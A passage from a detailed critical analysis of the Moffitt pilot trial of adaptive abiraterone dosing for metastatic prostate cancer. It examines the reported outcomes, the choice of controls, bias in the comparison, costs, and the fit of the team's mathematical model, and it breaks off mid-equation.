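where t is the number of days and r is the growth rate per day. The time that his PSA takes to double is therefore 0.693/r, and the time that it takes to rise tenfold is 2.303/r. The next table gives both for each of the six periods, from the slowest growth to the fastest.

| Growth rate per day | Days to double | Days to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0059 | 117 | 390 |
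| 0.0076 | 91 | 303 |
| 0.0091 | 76 | 253 |
| 0.0100 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.0160 | 43 | 144 |
| 0.0170 | 41 | 135 |

If he had stopped abiraterone at exactly half of his original PSA and restarted at exactly the original level, each break would have lasted one PSA doubling time, and the six breaks would have totalled about 440 days. His breaks were probably much longer. By the 2017 analysis he had taken only 21% of the standard dose, so he had been off the drug for about 79% of the time. At that rate he would have spent about 1,420 of 1,800 days on breaks, close to the 1,455 days that six tenfold rises in PSA would take. This suggests that his PSA usually fell to around a tenth of its original level, well past the 50% threshold, before it began to climb again. The estimate is rough, because his share of time off the drug may have changed after 2017.

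If those six periods were all of his breaks, his full cycles averaged about ten months. In the first 11 men, cycles lasted from three months to more than a year.

### The interim results

When Zhang and colleagues published their first results in November 2017, 11 men had been on the trial for more than 10 months. Only one had progressed on scans, at month 11. Two others had a rise in PSA that counted as progression, at 21 and 28 months, but their scans showed no progression and they stayed on the trial. The trial was mainly designed to measure whether PSA fell by more than half when men restarted abiraterone for a third cycle, and it did in all four men who had completed two cycles.

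Two men decided at months 17 and 20 to stop leuprolide, which suppressed their testosterone, but they kept taking abiraterone. None of the 11 had side effects serious enough to require stopping abiraterone and prednisone. On average, the men had taken 47% of the dose they would have received on continuous treatment.

Only one man in the adaptive group had progressed on scans, so the team could not yet calculate a median time to progression, but it worked out that the median would be at least 27 months. In the contemporaneous cohort, which was treated continuously, 14 of 16 men had already progressed, with a median of 14 months. The team also ran a deliberately pessimistic comparison that counted every man in both groups as having progressed on the day of the analysis. The mean time to progression was then 24 months for the adaptive group and 13.2 months for the continuous group, a statistically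 significant difference.

In a conference abstract, Zhang and colleagues reported results as of January 2019, when 15 men had more than 11 months of follow-up. Each man's first break from abiraterone had lasted at least three months, and seven men had completed two or more cycles. Six had left the study because scans showed progression, at 11, 20.4, 30, 30.5, 38 and 53 months. The team reported a median time to progression of at least 30 months and average drug use of 49% of the continuous dose.

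In the abstract, these months run from each man's first dose of abiraterone, which he took before joining the trial. The man who progressed at 53 months must have started the drug by late summer 2014, well before the trial opened in 2015.

Gatenby and the biochemist James DeGregori gave a slightly different account that August in their Scientific American article *Darwin’s Ideas on Evolution Drive a Radical New Approach*. They reported that 18 men had enrolled and 11 were still on treatment, with the cancer under control for an average of at least 34 months on 40% of the usual dose.

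### The 2022 results

The main report was published in June 2022, with data up to 1 January that year. Between June 2015 and January 2019, Zhang and colleagues enrolled 17 men whose results they could evaluate, and compared them with the 16 men on continuous abiraterone.

The two groups looked similar at the start. The adaptive group had a mean age of 67 and a mean PSA of 29.7 before abiraterone, compared with 68 and 36.5 in the continuous group. Most men in both groups had cancer in their bones. The median Gleason score was 8 in the adaptive group and 7 in the continuous group. This score grades how abnormal the cancer cells look under a microscope, in practice from 6 to 10. PSA had halved within two months of starting abiraterone in 15 of the 17 adaptive patients and 12 of the 16 continuous patients.

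| Outcome | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous dosing (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression on scans | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| On treatment without progression on scans | 4 | 0 |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). The team reported p-values below 0.001 for both time to progression and survival.

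The median of 14.3 months for continuous dosing was a little longer than the 13.0 months in another recent report on ordinary patients. Zhang and colleagues thought this might be because their comparison group included only men whose PSA had halved on abiraterone, which the trial also required of its participants.

The four men without progression had been on the trial for 53 to 70 months according to the paper's text, or 52 to 69 according to the caption of its main graph. Moffitt Cancer Center's *Is Adaptive Therapy in Prostate Cancer Patients a Promising Treatment?*, a summary of an April 2022 talk by Zhang, adds that five of the 17 men had completed at least five cycles.

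The two main papers describe the comparison group differently. In 2017 the team said the group was made up of men the same doctors had treated within the past five years, some treated before the trial opened and others who had chosen not to join. In 2022 the team said all 16 men had been treated while the trial was enrolling and had chosen continuous dosing, so the men chose their own groups rather than being randomly assigned.

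The trial continued after the 2022 paper. The ClinicalTrials.gov record for *Adaptive Abiraterone Therapy for Metastatic Castration Resistant Prostate Cancer*, which the sponsor last updated in December 2025, lists 19 participants, two more than in the paper. It lists the study as active but closed to new patients, with a completion date of June 2026.

### How much the men varied

The men's results varied widely around the medians. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues list a time to progression for 16 of the men on adaptive therapy. The next table orders those times from shortest to longest and adds PSA and drug use for the men who also appear in the 2017 paper.

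| Patient | PSA before abiraterone (ng/ml) | Share of continuous dose by 2017 | Listed time to progression (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 17.33 | 45% | 10.7 |
| 1018 | – | – | 10.8 |
| 1004 | – | – | 11.0 |
| 1009 | 13.55 | 53% | 17.0 |
| 1015 | – | – | 20.4 |
| 1020 | – | – | 23.0 |
| 1011 | 2.42 | 53% | 25.4 |
| 1007 | 109.4 | 21% | 30.1 |
| 1001 | 6.06 | 62% | 30.6 |
| 1016 | – | – | 31.4 |
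| 1017 | – | – | 35.5 |
| 1005 | 95.86 | 87% | 38.0 |
| 1006 | 15.25 | 23% | 42.8 |
| 1014 | 11.83 | 52% | 50.0 |
| 1003 | 68 | 42% | 53.1 |
| 1012 | 4.17 | 21% | 54.0 |

The longest time is about five times the shortest. Three men had times under a year, which is shorter than the median for continuous dosing. The same appendix lists times for 15 of the 16 men on continuous abiraterone, from 3.2 to 26.0 months. Nine of the adaptive patients had longer times than any of those 15 men, and the other seven fell within that range.

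A man's starting PSA was a poor guide to how long he went without progression, and so was the amount of drug he took. Patients 1011 and 1012 both began with very low PSA levels, but patient 1012 went more than twice as long without progression. Patients 1007 and 1012 had each taken 21% of the continuous dose by 2017, and they went 30.1 and 54.0 months, while patient 1005 took 87% and went 38.0 months. With so few men, the pilot could easily have missed a real relationship.

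Some of the listed times are lengths of follow-up for men who had not progressed, such as patient 1012. His 54.0 months is shorter than the 1,800 days the paper gives for him elsewhere, so the team probably compiled the list before the final cut-off. Patient 1003 appears to be the man who progressed at 53 months in the 2019 abstract.

The simple median of the 16 times to progression listed for the adaptive group in the 2022 appendix is about 30.4 months, compared with the published 33.5. For the continuous group, the median of the 15 listed times is 13.8 months, close to the published 14.3. The adaptive list omits patient 1002, whom the team excluded from its analysis because he did not follow the protocol. He was among the 11 men in the 2017 results, with a PSA of 58.57 and 55% of the continuous dose. Patient 1004 is missing from the 2017 results, but the appendix gives his time to progression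 as 11.0 months.

### Drug use and cost

The 2022 paper is inconsistent about how much abiraterone the men avoided. In the abstract and results, Zhang and colleagues state that the men took 54% of the continuous dose and were off the drug 46% of the time, but in the discussion they state that the men were off it 54% of the time. One of these must be a mistake. The discussion's figure implies that the men took about 46% of the dose, which is closer to the earlier averages of 47% and 49% and fits Moffitt's summary of the 2022 talk, which puts drug use below 50%. But the average could also have risen to 54% as men whose PSA no longer responded went back to taking the drug without breaks.

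The team did not measure quality of life, so the pilot offers no direct evidence of how the men felt during their breaks.

Mason and colleagues, most of them also at Moffitt, estimated how much money the treatment breaks saved. They used billing records for 15 men on adaptive therapy and 21 on continuous abiraterone, from the first dose until scans showed that the cancer had progressed, and priced the care at 2018 US Medicare rates.

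| Average cost per patient per year | Adaptive therapy | Continuous dosing |
|---|---|---|
| All care | $79,093 | $146,782 |
| All care except abiraterone | $13,883 | $22,322 |
| Other drugs | $1,392 | $7,745 |
| Scans | $6,593 | $2,672 |

Adaptive therapy saved a total of $67,689 per patient per year, which Zhang and colleagues round to $70,000. Nearly all of the saving came from buying less abiraterone. The difference in the cost of other care was not statistically significant, although spending on other drugs was significantly higher for the men on continuous dosing, mainly because of denosumab, which protects against bone loss. Scans cost more on adaptive therapy because the trial required them frequently.

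Median time to progression was also longer with adaptive therapy in this analysis, at 25.8 months compared with 12.1 for continuous dosing. These medians differ from those in the 2022 paper because Mason and colleagues used an earlier cut-off and a larger comparison group. They estimated that two years of adaptive therapy cost $158,186, only $11,404 more than one year of continuous dosing.

The saving depends heavily on the drug's price. Mason and colleagues used the branded version's wholesale price of $108 per 250 mg, less a 13% discount. Generic versions were already on sale for $14 to $97, with most manufacturers charging $92 or $97. The researchers expected a much smaller saving at the lowest price. At $14 with the same discount, a year of full dosing would cost about $17,800, so halving the dose would save roughly $9,000.

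## Does the pilot's comparison show that patients did better?

Men on adaptive therapy went a median of 33.5 months without progression on scans, compared with 14.3 months for men on continuous abiraterone. Some of that gap probably came from how the team chose the two groups and counted their progressions. The team's published data suggest that the most obvious of these problems cannot explain the whole gap. But without random assignment, nobody can say how much of the rest was due to the adaptive schedule.

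### Mistry's critique and the team's reply

Hitesh Mistry of the University of Manchester's pharmacy division published the most direct challenge, *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (2021). He objected to the 2017 paper's comparisons with both the 16 other Moffitt patients and the phase 3 trial COU-AA-302. He concluded that there was still no evidence that adaptive dosing was better, and that patients should stay on continuous dosing until someone ran a good randomised trial.

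Mistry's first objection was that the 2017 paper gave no information about the 16 controls' health at the start. Several blood tests predict how long a man will do well on abiraterone, whatever his schedule. Mistry named lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells), alkaline phosphatase (which often rises when cancer is in the bones) and haemoglobin. If the adaptive group started with better values, that alone could explain why they did well for longer.

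Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) partly answered this in *Response to Mistry*. They published each man's Gleason score, starting PSA and sites of metastasis, and found no significant difference between the groups in Gleason score (p = 0.77) or PSA (p = 0.69). Haemoglobin was above 10 in both groups. Doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the controls, so nobody can compare the groups on it. The reply gives no figures for alkaline phosphatase.

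These tests would usually miss a moderate imbalance between the groups. With 16 or 17 men in each group, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. One group could also have been considerably more anaemic than the other, even with the same minimum for haemoglobin.

The individual records show that the two groups were slightly less alike than their averages suggest. Seven of the 16 controls had a PSA above 50, compared with four of the 17 men on adaptive therapy. Five controls had cancer in both bone and lymph nodes, compared with one man on adaptive therapy. The team's summary of metastatic sites doesn't show this second difference, because it groups all men with bone disease together, whether or not their lymph nodes were affected. Chance could easily have produced both differences, and the second seems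 to matter little. If the 2022 appendix numbers the controls in the same order as the reply, leaving out the men with cancer in both places raises the control group's median time to progression only from 13.8 to 15.0 months.

Mistry's other objection was to the comparison with COU-AA-302. Men could join the pilot only after abiraterone had halved their PSA, whereas the 546 men who took abiraterone in COU-AA-302 enrolled before their first dose. The phase 3 group therefore included men whose cancer never responded to the drug, and the pilot excluded such men.

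A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 60% of men respond to abiraterone and that every non-responder progresses before any responder does. Suppose also that the whole group progresses at a constant rate, with the COU-AA-302 median of 16.5 months. The responders' median is then the time at which 30% of the whole group is still free of progression:

16.5 × ln(0.3) / ln(0.5) ≈ 28.7 months

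That is close to the pilot's result, even though nobody in this example changed schedule. Real responders and non-responders would overlap, so the true effect of selection is smaller than it is here. Still, the comparison with COU-AA-302 is very weak evidence for the adaptive schedule.

Zhang and colleagues largely accepted this point. They called both comparison groups "imperfect controls" and wrote that they had raised the same questions themselves. They could not pick out a subgroup resembling their own patients from the published phase 3 data, so the longer time to progression could have reflected either a benefit or the selection of favourable cases. They had therefore added the Moffitt controls, whose PSA had also halved on abiraterone.

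They also defended their 2017 analysis as conservative, because it had counted every man on adaptive therapy as progressing on the day of the analysis. This guards against overestimating how long those men would go without progressing, but it does not rule out that they would have gone longer on any schedule.

The Moffitt controls are a fairer comparison than the phase 3 patients, but they did surprisingly badly. Although all of them had responded to abiraterone, their median time to progression was 14.3 months, compared with 16.5 in the unselected phase 3 group, and their median survival was 31.3 months, compared with 34.7. This may be because ordinary patients tend to be frailer than trial volunteers. Or it may be chance, since the control group's listed times are compatible with a true median time to progression anywhere from about 6.5 to 17.7 months. Either way, adaptive therapy may look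 better than it is because the controls did poorly.

### What the eLife reviewers asked

The journal eLife published the 2022 results with comments from two anonymous reviewers. One wrote that the longer follow-up "clearly confirms" the earlier finding that adaptive therapy improved time to progression and survival. Most of this reviewer's requests were about the mathematical model.

The other reviewer asked for evidence that the groups were similar in more respects, especially earlier treatment, and noted that there were too few men for a multivariate analysis, which would adjust for several differences at once. In response, Zhang and colleagues added a table of earlier treatments:

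| Before abiraterone | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous dosing (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Androgen deprivation before the cancer had spread | 7 | 5 |
| Less than 12 months of androgen deprivation | 3 | 3 |
| Sipuleucel-T | 6 | 5 |

The second row is the most useful, because a cancer that quickly stops responding to androgen deprivation tends to be aggressive, and the groups had equal numbers of men with such cancers. Men with quite different treatment histories can meet the same entry rules, so the team went too far in concluding that the two groups' histories were "identical" because everyone met those rules.

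The same reviewer asked what share of all men with castration-resistant cancer might benefit, given that some never respond to abiraterone. Zhang and colleagues answered with a graph of time to progression against the estimated share of resistant cells before treatment. In that graph, men on adaptive therapy did better at every level of resistance. However, the graph covers only men who had responded to abiraterone, so it does not show what share of all men might benefit. A second limitation is that the team estimated the share of resistant cells by fitting its model to PSA records.

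In the published decision letter, neither reviewer asked how the team had found its controls or whether progression meant the same thing in both groups.

### How the team chose the controls

The team has given two accounts of the control group that are hard to reconcile. One includes men treated before the trial opened, and the other includes only men who chose not to join. The 2021 reply supports the second account. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had found the men by searching the charts of patients treated during enrolment, but in a note under one of the paper's tables they called them a "historical control". The group still had 16 men, and its median rose only from 14 months to 14.3, so these are probably the same men.

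The two descriptions imply different biases. A man who took abiraterone before the trial opened could not have joined it, so his preferences did not put him in the control group. But he may have had fewer drugs available after abiraterone failed, which would shorten his survival more than his time to progression. In the STAMPEDE trials, median survival differed by six months between two control groups that enrolled a few years apart.

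Men who could have joined but declined may also bias the comparison. A man who feels well and whose PSA has fallen sharply may be happy to stop a cancer drug for a few months, while one with a worrying scan may want to keep taking it, and his doctor may agree. Such choices would put men with better prospects in the adaptive group. The opposite could also happen, for example if frail men were keener to avoid side effects, but the team did not report why anyone declined.

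More men in the adaptive group saw their PSA halve within a month of starting abiraterone, which hints that their tumours were more responsive from the start, though the difference was small by two months. Zhang and colleagues attribute this early difference to more frequent PSA tests in the trial. But men could join only after their PSA had halved, so the trial's testing schedule cannot easily explain how fast it fell beforehand. Doctors may have tested likely candidates more often, or those men's tumours may really have responded faster.

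Other differences favoured the controls. In 2017 the team described the controls as well enough to do at least light work, whereas the trial also accepted men who could look after themselves but not work. The controls probably also had fewer scans, since men on continuous abiraterone had much lower scanning costs in the analysis by Mason and colleagues. Less frequent scanning detects progression later, which lengthens the recorded time to progression.

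The 2022 paper does not report how many eligible men on continuous abiraterone the 16 controls were drawn from. According to the 2021 reply, the team applied no selection criteria beyond the trial's own. The cost analysis used 21 men on continuous abiraterone and also found a large gap, so the result does not depend on the particular list of 16, though the two lists may overlap heavily.

The comparison also seems to have been an afterthought. The trial plan on the National Cancer Institute's website includes a retrospective group of men on daily abiraterone, but only to compare tissue stains and imaging. It also includes a separate comparison of costs with standard care. A team that picks its control group and statistical tests after seeing some of the results has more freedom to find a difference, even if it acts in good faith.

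Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had chosen the cohort size to detect a 50% increase in time to progression. By the standard formula, a comparison of two equal groups would need about 190 progressions to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, and the pilot and its controls had at most 29. Such a small comparison could still reach statistical significance because the observed increase was much larger than 50%. But because only large differences can reach significance in a small study, the estimates that do so tend to be too high.

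### Progression during a treatment break

Time to progression was measured up to the first progression on scans for men on continuous abiraterone. For men on adaptive therapy, it was measured up to the first progression that occurred while they were taking the drug, so progression during a break did not count.

The trial's rule can give two men different times to progression even if their scans both first show new tumours at month 14. A man on continuous treatment would have a time of 14 months. A man on adaptive therapy who was on a break at month 14 could restart abiraterone, respond, and then progress on the drug at month 25, and his time would be 25 months.

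There is a case for the trial's rule, because growth off treatment does not show that a cancer is resistant. If the tumour shrinks again on abiraterone, the drug still works, and keeping it working is the point of adaptive therapy. But new bone tumours can cause pain or fractures whether or not the patient is taking the drug at the time, so a fair comparison would also report the time to first progression on any scan.

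The rule can only lengthen the times in the adaptive group. It is unclear by how much, because neither main paper gives the number of men who progressed during a break. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues reported that only one of the 11 men had progressed on scans, which suggests that the other ten had not yet progressed during a break. The 2022 paper repeats the rule but does not report how often the team used it.

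Overall survival avoids this problem, because a death counts the same in both groups. Here too the adaptive group did better, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues give a hazard ratio of 0.41 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.83, and a p-value below 0.001. An interval that wide implies a p-value of about 0.01:

standard error = ln(0.83 / 0.20) / 3.92 ≈ 0.36

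z = ln(0.41) / 0.36 ≈ −2.5, so p ≈ 0.01

That would still be significant by the usual standard, but it is at least ten times the reported figure.

The survival results also hint at selection. The gap between median progression and median death, a rough guide to how long men lived after progression, was about 25 months in the adaptive group and 17 in the control group. The men on adaptive therapy seem to have lived longer even after the schedule stopped working for them. They may have been healthier to begin with or had better treatment afterwards; according to the 2021 reply, some went on to join trials of new drugs. Adaptive therapy may also have left them with tumours that were easier to treat, but the pilot can't show which explanation is right.

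### Guaranteed time and missing patients

Before a man can join a trial like this one, he has to start abiraterone, wait for his PSA to halve, hear about the trial and agree to take part. If his cancer progresses in the meantime, he never joins. Once he joins, the months he has already survived without progression count towards his result. Statisticians call this distortion guarantee-time bias, or immortal time bias.

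The man whose cancer progressed at 53 months is a clear example. The team counted his time from his first dose of abiraterone, which he had taken by late summer 2014, but the trial enrolled nobody until June 2015. Roughly nine or more of his 53 months were therefore guaranteed, and he probably spent them on ordinary continuous treatment. Most of the men may have joined much sooner after their first dose, but the papers do not list the dates.

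The controls had a weaker guarantee. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues required them to have at least six months of follow-up after the first dose. A man could meet that condition even if his cancer had progressed, and three of the controls in the 2022 appendix progressed within five months.

The 2017 analysis may have added to the bias. It covered 11 men who had been on the trial for more than 10 months. If that meant they had stayed on the trial for that long, the analysis excluded anyone whose treatment had failed quickly. The rule would not have added bias if it included every man who had joined at least 10 months earlier, whatever had happened to him since.

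Patient 1004 is missing from the 2017 results, although his number falls between those of men whom the team included, which suggests that he joined at about the same time. If his listed time to progression of 11.0 months also runs from his first dose, he spent less than 11 months on the trial, and perhaps less than 10. He also had the highest possible Gleason score, 10. The team has not explained his absence. The 2021 reply states that two of the 11 men had progressed by the time of the 2017 report, but that report gives only one.

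Including him would not have overturned the 2017 comparison with the Moffitt controls. Two of 12 men would have progressed instead of one of 11, compared with 14 of 16 controls, and the p-value would still have been below 0.001. The comparison with COU-AA-302 was less robust. If his PSA had also progressed by 11 months, including him would have raised the p-value for time to PSA progression from 0.006 to about 0.02.

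The 2022 paper reports on 17 "evaluable" patients without defining the term, which raises a similar question. The registration on Veeva lists 19 participants, while Moffitt Cancer Center says 17 enrolled. The patient numbers run from 1001 to 1020, with 1008, 1013 and 1019 missing. Some of the missing numbers may belong to men who failed the entry checks or who joined and soon dropped out.

According to the 2021 reply, every man who enrolled completed at least one full cycle of treatment. That would be impressive if the team counted everyone who joined. But if the team counted only men who completed a cycle, it would be true by definition, and every man counted would be guaranteed several months on the treatment. Trials normally avoid this problem by analysing every participant in his original group, even if he stops treatment, because men often stop when a treatment is going badly.

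Patient 1002 shows that the team did not follow that rule consistently. Excluding him for not following the protocol leaves 16 of the 17 men listed in the reply, but the caption of the main graph gives 17 men on adaptive therapy.

The published median is also hard to reproduce. The paper gives a median of 33.5 months for adaptive therapy, but a preprint posted six months earlier, *Multidisciplinary analysis of evolution based Abiraterone treatment* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), gave 30.4, which matches the 16 times listed in the appendix. Adding a seventeenth man cannot explain the change, because the median would stay between 30.1 and 30.6 whatever his time was. Some of the shorter times must have changed, or must belong to men who had not yet progressed when the team drew up the list. The lower figure is safer to use.

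### Recalculating the gap

The appendix can be used to test how much of the gap comes from early progression. None of the 16 men listed on adaptive therapy progressed before 10.7 months, while seven of the 15 listed controls progressed before 10 months, at 3.2, 4.0, 4.2, 6.5, 7.0, 9.0 and 9.0 months. If both groups had the same risk, the chance of all seven early progressions falling among the controls would be about 1 in 400. Either adaptive therapy prevented early progression, or men who were going to progress early did not end up in the adaptive group.

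If the second explanation is entirely correct, the fair comparison is between men in both groups who reached 10 months without progression. That leaves all 16 men on adaptive therapy and eight controls, whose times were 13.8, 14.8, 15.0, 17.3, 17.7, 19.6, 25.0 and 26.0 months. The control median rises from 13.8 to 17.5 months.

The next table gives this result and two harsher tests. The first compares the adaptive group with only the four controls who lasted longest. The second adds three men to the adaptive group, to match the 19 in the registration, and assumes that all three progressed immediately.

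| Men compared | Adaptive median | Continuous median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone listed | 30.4 months | 13.8 months | 17 months |
| Controls who progressed before 10 months left out | 30.4 months | 17.5 months | 13 months |
| Only the four longest-lasting controls | 30.4 months | 22.3 months | 8 months |
| Early controls left out, three immediate failures added to the adaptive group | 25.4 months | 17.5 months | 8 months |

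Leaving out the early progressors removes a little under a quarter of the gap. About half the gap remains even in the last test, which is unfair to adaptive therapy. That test certainly treats patient 1002 too unfavourably, since he had been on the trial for more than 10 months by the time of the 2017 analysis.

The times listed for men who had not yet progressed, such as patient 1012, are censored, so their true times to progression are longer. Longer times could raise the adaptive group's median or leave it unchanged, but could not lower it, so censoring cannot have inflated the median in the table. None of the controls' times are censored, because all of them had progressed.

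The evidence gets weaker when the early progressors are removed. The team used a log-rank test, which checks whether men in one group progressed more often than expected, given how many in each group were still at risk at each progression. It gives a p-value of about 0.0001 for everyone listed and about 0.01 without the seven early controls. A rank-sum test, which checks only whether men in one group tended to have longer times than men in the other, gives about 0.07 for the 24 remaining men. With only eight controls left, the result depends on the choice of test.

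None of this removes selection that acts after the tenth month. Men with slow-growing cancers may be more likely to join a trial of treatment breaks, and their cancers will still be slow-growing two years later. Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap, because nine of the 16 men on adaptive therapy outlasted every listed control. The endpoint rule could also explain part of the gap, and we can't correct for that using the appendix because it lists only one time per man.

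The team's wording became more confident between 2021 and 2022, although the control group was no more reliable. In their reply to Mistry, they called the pilot a proof of concept that needed confirmation. A year later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had confirmed adaptive therapy's superiority and that their approach might reduce the need for large, expensive trials, though they also called for validation in larger groups. They had planned a randomised trial of their own but dropped it when doctors began prescribing abiraterone earlier in the disease. That left the comparison to other trials, including the randomised trial ANZadapt.

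## Do the pilot's data show that competition between cells was the cause?

The pilot's data do not show that competition between sensitive and resistant cells was the cause. Even if adaptive therapy did help the men, it may have helped for another reason. For example, *The effect of tumor composition on the success of adaptive therapy* (Salvioli, Vandelaer and colleagues, 2024) describes an older model of prostate cancer in which some cells become resistant through reversible changes. If such cells became sensitive again during a break from abiraterone, pausing the drug would help even if no cell slowed the growth of any other.

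The team's evidence for competition comes from a mathematical model that it fitted to the men's PSA records. The team has not published a count of resistant cells for any of the men.

### How the team fitted the model

Zhang and colleagues fitted the two-population model to the records of 17 men on adaptive therapy, including patient 1002, and 15 of the controls.

The researchers first estimated how fast each type of cell grows. For sensitive cells, they used rises in PSA while men were off abiraterone, before the first dose or during a break. For resistant cells, they used rises in PSA in 11 controls who were still taking the drug after their cancer had progressed. They then used a computer to search for values of the model's remaining parameters that brought its PSA curves closest to the real ones. In this fit, PSA readings at a change of treatment counted five times as much as the others.

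| Quantity | Value | Same for every man? | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of sensitive cells | 0.0156 per day | Yes | PSA rises off abiraterone |
| Growth rate of resistant cells | 0.0091 per day | Yes | PSA rises on abiraterone after progression |
| Effect of resistant cells on sensitive ones | 1 | Yes | Assumption |
| α, effect of sensitive cells on resistant ones | 6 | Yes | Computer search |
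| β, multiplier for both growth rates | 8 | Yes | Computer search |
| Starting numbers of sensitive and resistant cells | Varies | No | Computer search |

The search covered values of α from 0 to 20 and arrived at about 6. Before the pilot, the team had assumed about 2. The paper gives no confidence interval for the new value, which also depends on the assumption that α is the same in every man. Zhang and colleagues call that assumption "almost certainly incorrect", but they feared that a model with a separate α for each man would fit almost any data.

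The pilot team interprets the slower growth of resistant cells as a sign that resistance puts them at a disadvantage. However, that disadvantage applies when the drug is absent, and the team measured the cells' growth while men were taking abiraterone. If the drug still slows resistant cells a little, they would grow more slowly during treatment even if resistance itself did not slow them.

The difference is also less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.05 suggests. The 34 estimates for sensitive cells come from only 23 men, and six of the estimates come from patient 1012. Among the controls, who supplied every estimate for resistant cells, the average growth rates are 0.0115 for sensitive cells and 0.0090 for resistant ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the 2017 model, the team had instead assumed that resistant cells grow about twice as fast as sensitive ones. Salvioli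 and colleagues trace those rates to cancer cells grown in the laboratory.

### What the team concluded

The higher value of α made lasting control look possible. In the team's simulation of patient 1012, two to four treatment cycles nearly eliminated his resistant cells. Zhang and colleagues think the same may have happened in all four men who were still cycling on and off treatment after about five years. They suggest that more aggressive treatment might then cure such men.

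To explain why most of the men progressed if lasting control was possible, the team argued that they had been overtreated, because doctors had often stopped abiraterone so late that too few sensitive cells remained. When the team reran the simulations with every stop and start exactly on time, men who had progressed in the trial stayed under control for much longer. The simulations also predicted that every man in the control group would have done better on adaptive therapy, and that no man on adaptive therapy would have done better on continuous dosing.

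Overtreatment is a plausible explanation for the poor results, because there were real delays in stopping the drug. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, since good results can be counted as evidence of suppression and poor ones blamed on stopping too late. Patient 1012 fits this explanation poorly, because he had the best result but may have been badly overtreated himself. His long breaks suggest that his PSA usually fell to around a tenth of its original level.

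The team could have checked whether men who stopped the drug later also progressed sooner, but the paper reports no such comparison. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a man whose PSA falls slowly may both stay on the drug longer and have a more resistant cancer.

### A problem with the starting populations

In the model, the number of resistant cells (R) falls whenever R + αS exceeds 10,000, where S is the number of sensitive cells. With α at 6, about 1,667 sensitive cells are enough. An appendix to the 2022 paper lists the estimated cell populations of 31 men when they first took abiraterone. The smallest sensitive population is 1,868, so by the team's own estimates, the number of resistant cells was already falling in every man when treatment began.

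The next table shows the calculation for five of them. The last column shows how long the resistant population would take to halve at that day's rate. Patient C002 is a control.

| Patient | Sensitive cells (S) | Resistant cells (R) | R as a share of S | R + 6S | Days to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C002 | 1,868 | 1 | 0.05% | 11,207 | 79 |
| 1018 | 1,888 | 316 | 17% | 11,643 | 58 |
| 1012 | 2,531 | 706 | 28% | 15,890 | 16 |
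| 1010 | 2,408 | 1,765 | 73% | 16,213 | 15 |
| 1005 | 4,407 | 8 | 0.2% | 26,453 | 6 |

Patient 1010 is the hardest to explain. In the model, his resistant cells were halving every 15 days, yet they had reached 73% of the number of sensitive cells. If the model were right, delaying his first dose by three months would have nearly wiped them out.

The model's figure is so high only because his fitted starting values included many resistant cells. At his first PSA reading, before he took abiraterone, the fit had 1,001 resistant cells and 196 sensitive ones. Running the equations forward from there gives roughly the numbers in the table after about four weeks. But the model does not explain why a man who had never taken the drug should have had five resistant cells for every sensitive one.

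Resistant cells outnumber sensitive ones at the first reading in 10 of the 32 fits. This contradicts the first step of the analysis, in which the team assumed that nearly all cells are sensitive before treatment in order to measure the growth of sensitive cells. The team used ten controls for the pre-treatment part of that measurement, and the second step found mostly resistant cells in five of them.

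The explanation may be biological. All these men had already had androgen deprivation, which could have killed many sensitive cells and given resistant ones room to grow. The sensitive cells might then have recovered as the cancer became castration-resistant. The fitted model starts too late to represent this, so the PSA records cannot confirm this explanation.

The equations also limit how far PSA can fall. On abiraterone, the total number of cells cannot drop below 1,000, and the model makes PSA proportional to that total. Patient C002 started with 1,869 cells, so his modelled PSA could fall only to 54% of its original level, whereas every control's actual PSA at least halved. The team names him as one of three men whom the model fitted relatively poorly. For patient 1012, the limit is about 31%, but his long breaks suggest that his PSA fell to 10% of its original level.

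Zhang and colleagues also report that men with a larger estimated share of resistant cells at the start progressed sooner. In the controls, the rank correlation between that share and time to progression is −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But the estimated shares come from a fit to each man's whole PSA record, including any relapse. A control whose PSA rose early would therefore be assigned a large starting share of resistant cells, so the estimation method largely produces the correlation. In the 16 men on adaptive therapy, the correlation is only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Patient 1012 has the third-highest resistant share of the 16 but the longest time to progression.

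### If some cells make less PSA

The fit assumes that every cancer cell makes the same amount of PSA. Salvioli and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which androgen-dependent prostate cancer cells secreted ten times as much PSA as androgen-independent cells descended from them. If that ratio held in patients, a tumour with equal numbers of both types would get only 9% of its PSA from the resistant cells. A tumour could then still have many resistant cells when its PSA record seems to show them vanishing.

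Salvioli and colleagues varied each cell type's share of PSA production in the 2017 model and measured how long resistant cells took to become the majority. In the simulated patients who responded best, adaptive therapy delayed that point by 13% when all cell types made equal amounts of PSA, and by 32% when only the cells that depend on other cells' testosterone made it. In simulated patients who started with a few resistant cells, the same two assumptions gave delays of 89% and 146%. When only resistant cells made PSA, PSA never fell by half, so the drug was never stopped.

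Adaptive therapy did better whenever the simulated patient could pause treatment, which is reassuring for the schedule. However, the number and length of the cycles depended heavily on the assumption about PSA. The team estimated α from the shape of those cycles, so a wrong assumption about PSA could have distorted the estimate.

### A rival model of the same trial

Brady-Nicholls, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting patient-specific response to adaptive therapy in metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer*, fitted a different model to 16 men from the pilot. In their model, the resistant cells are stem cells, which can divide into two more stem cells or into one stem cell and one ordinary cancer cell. Abiraterone kills only the ordinary cells, and only these make PSA. The stem cells change in number according to

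dC/dt = [C / (C + D)] × p × λ × C

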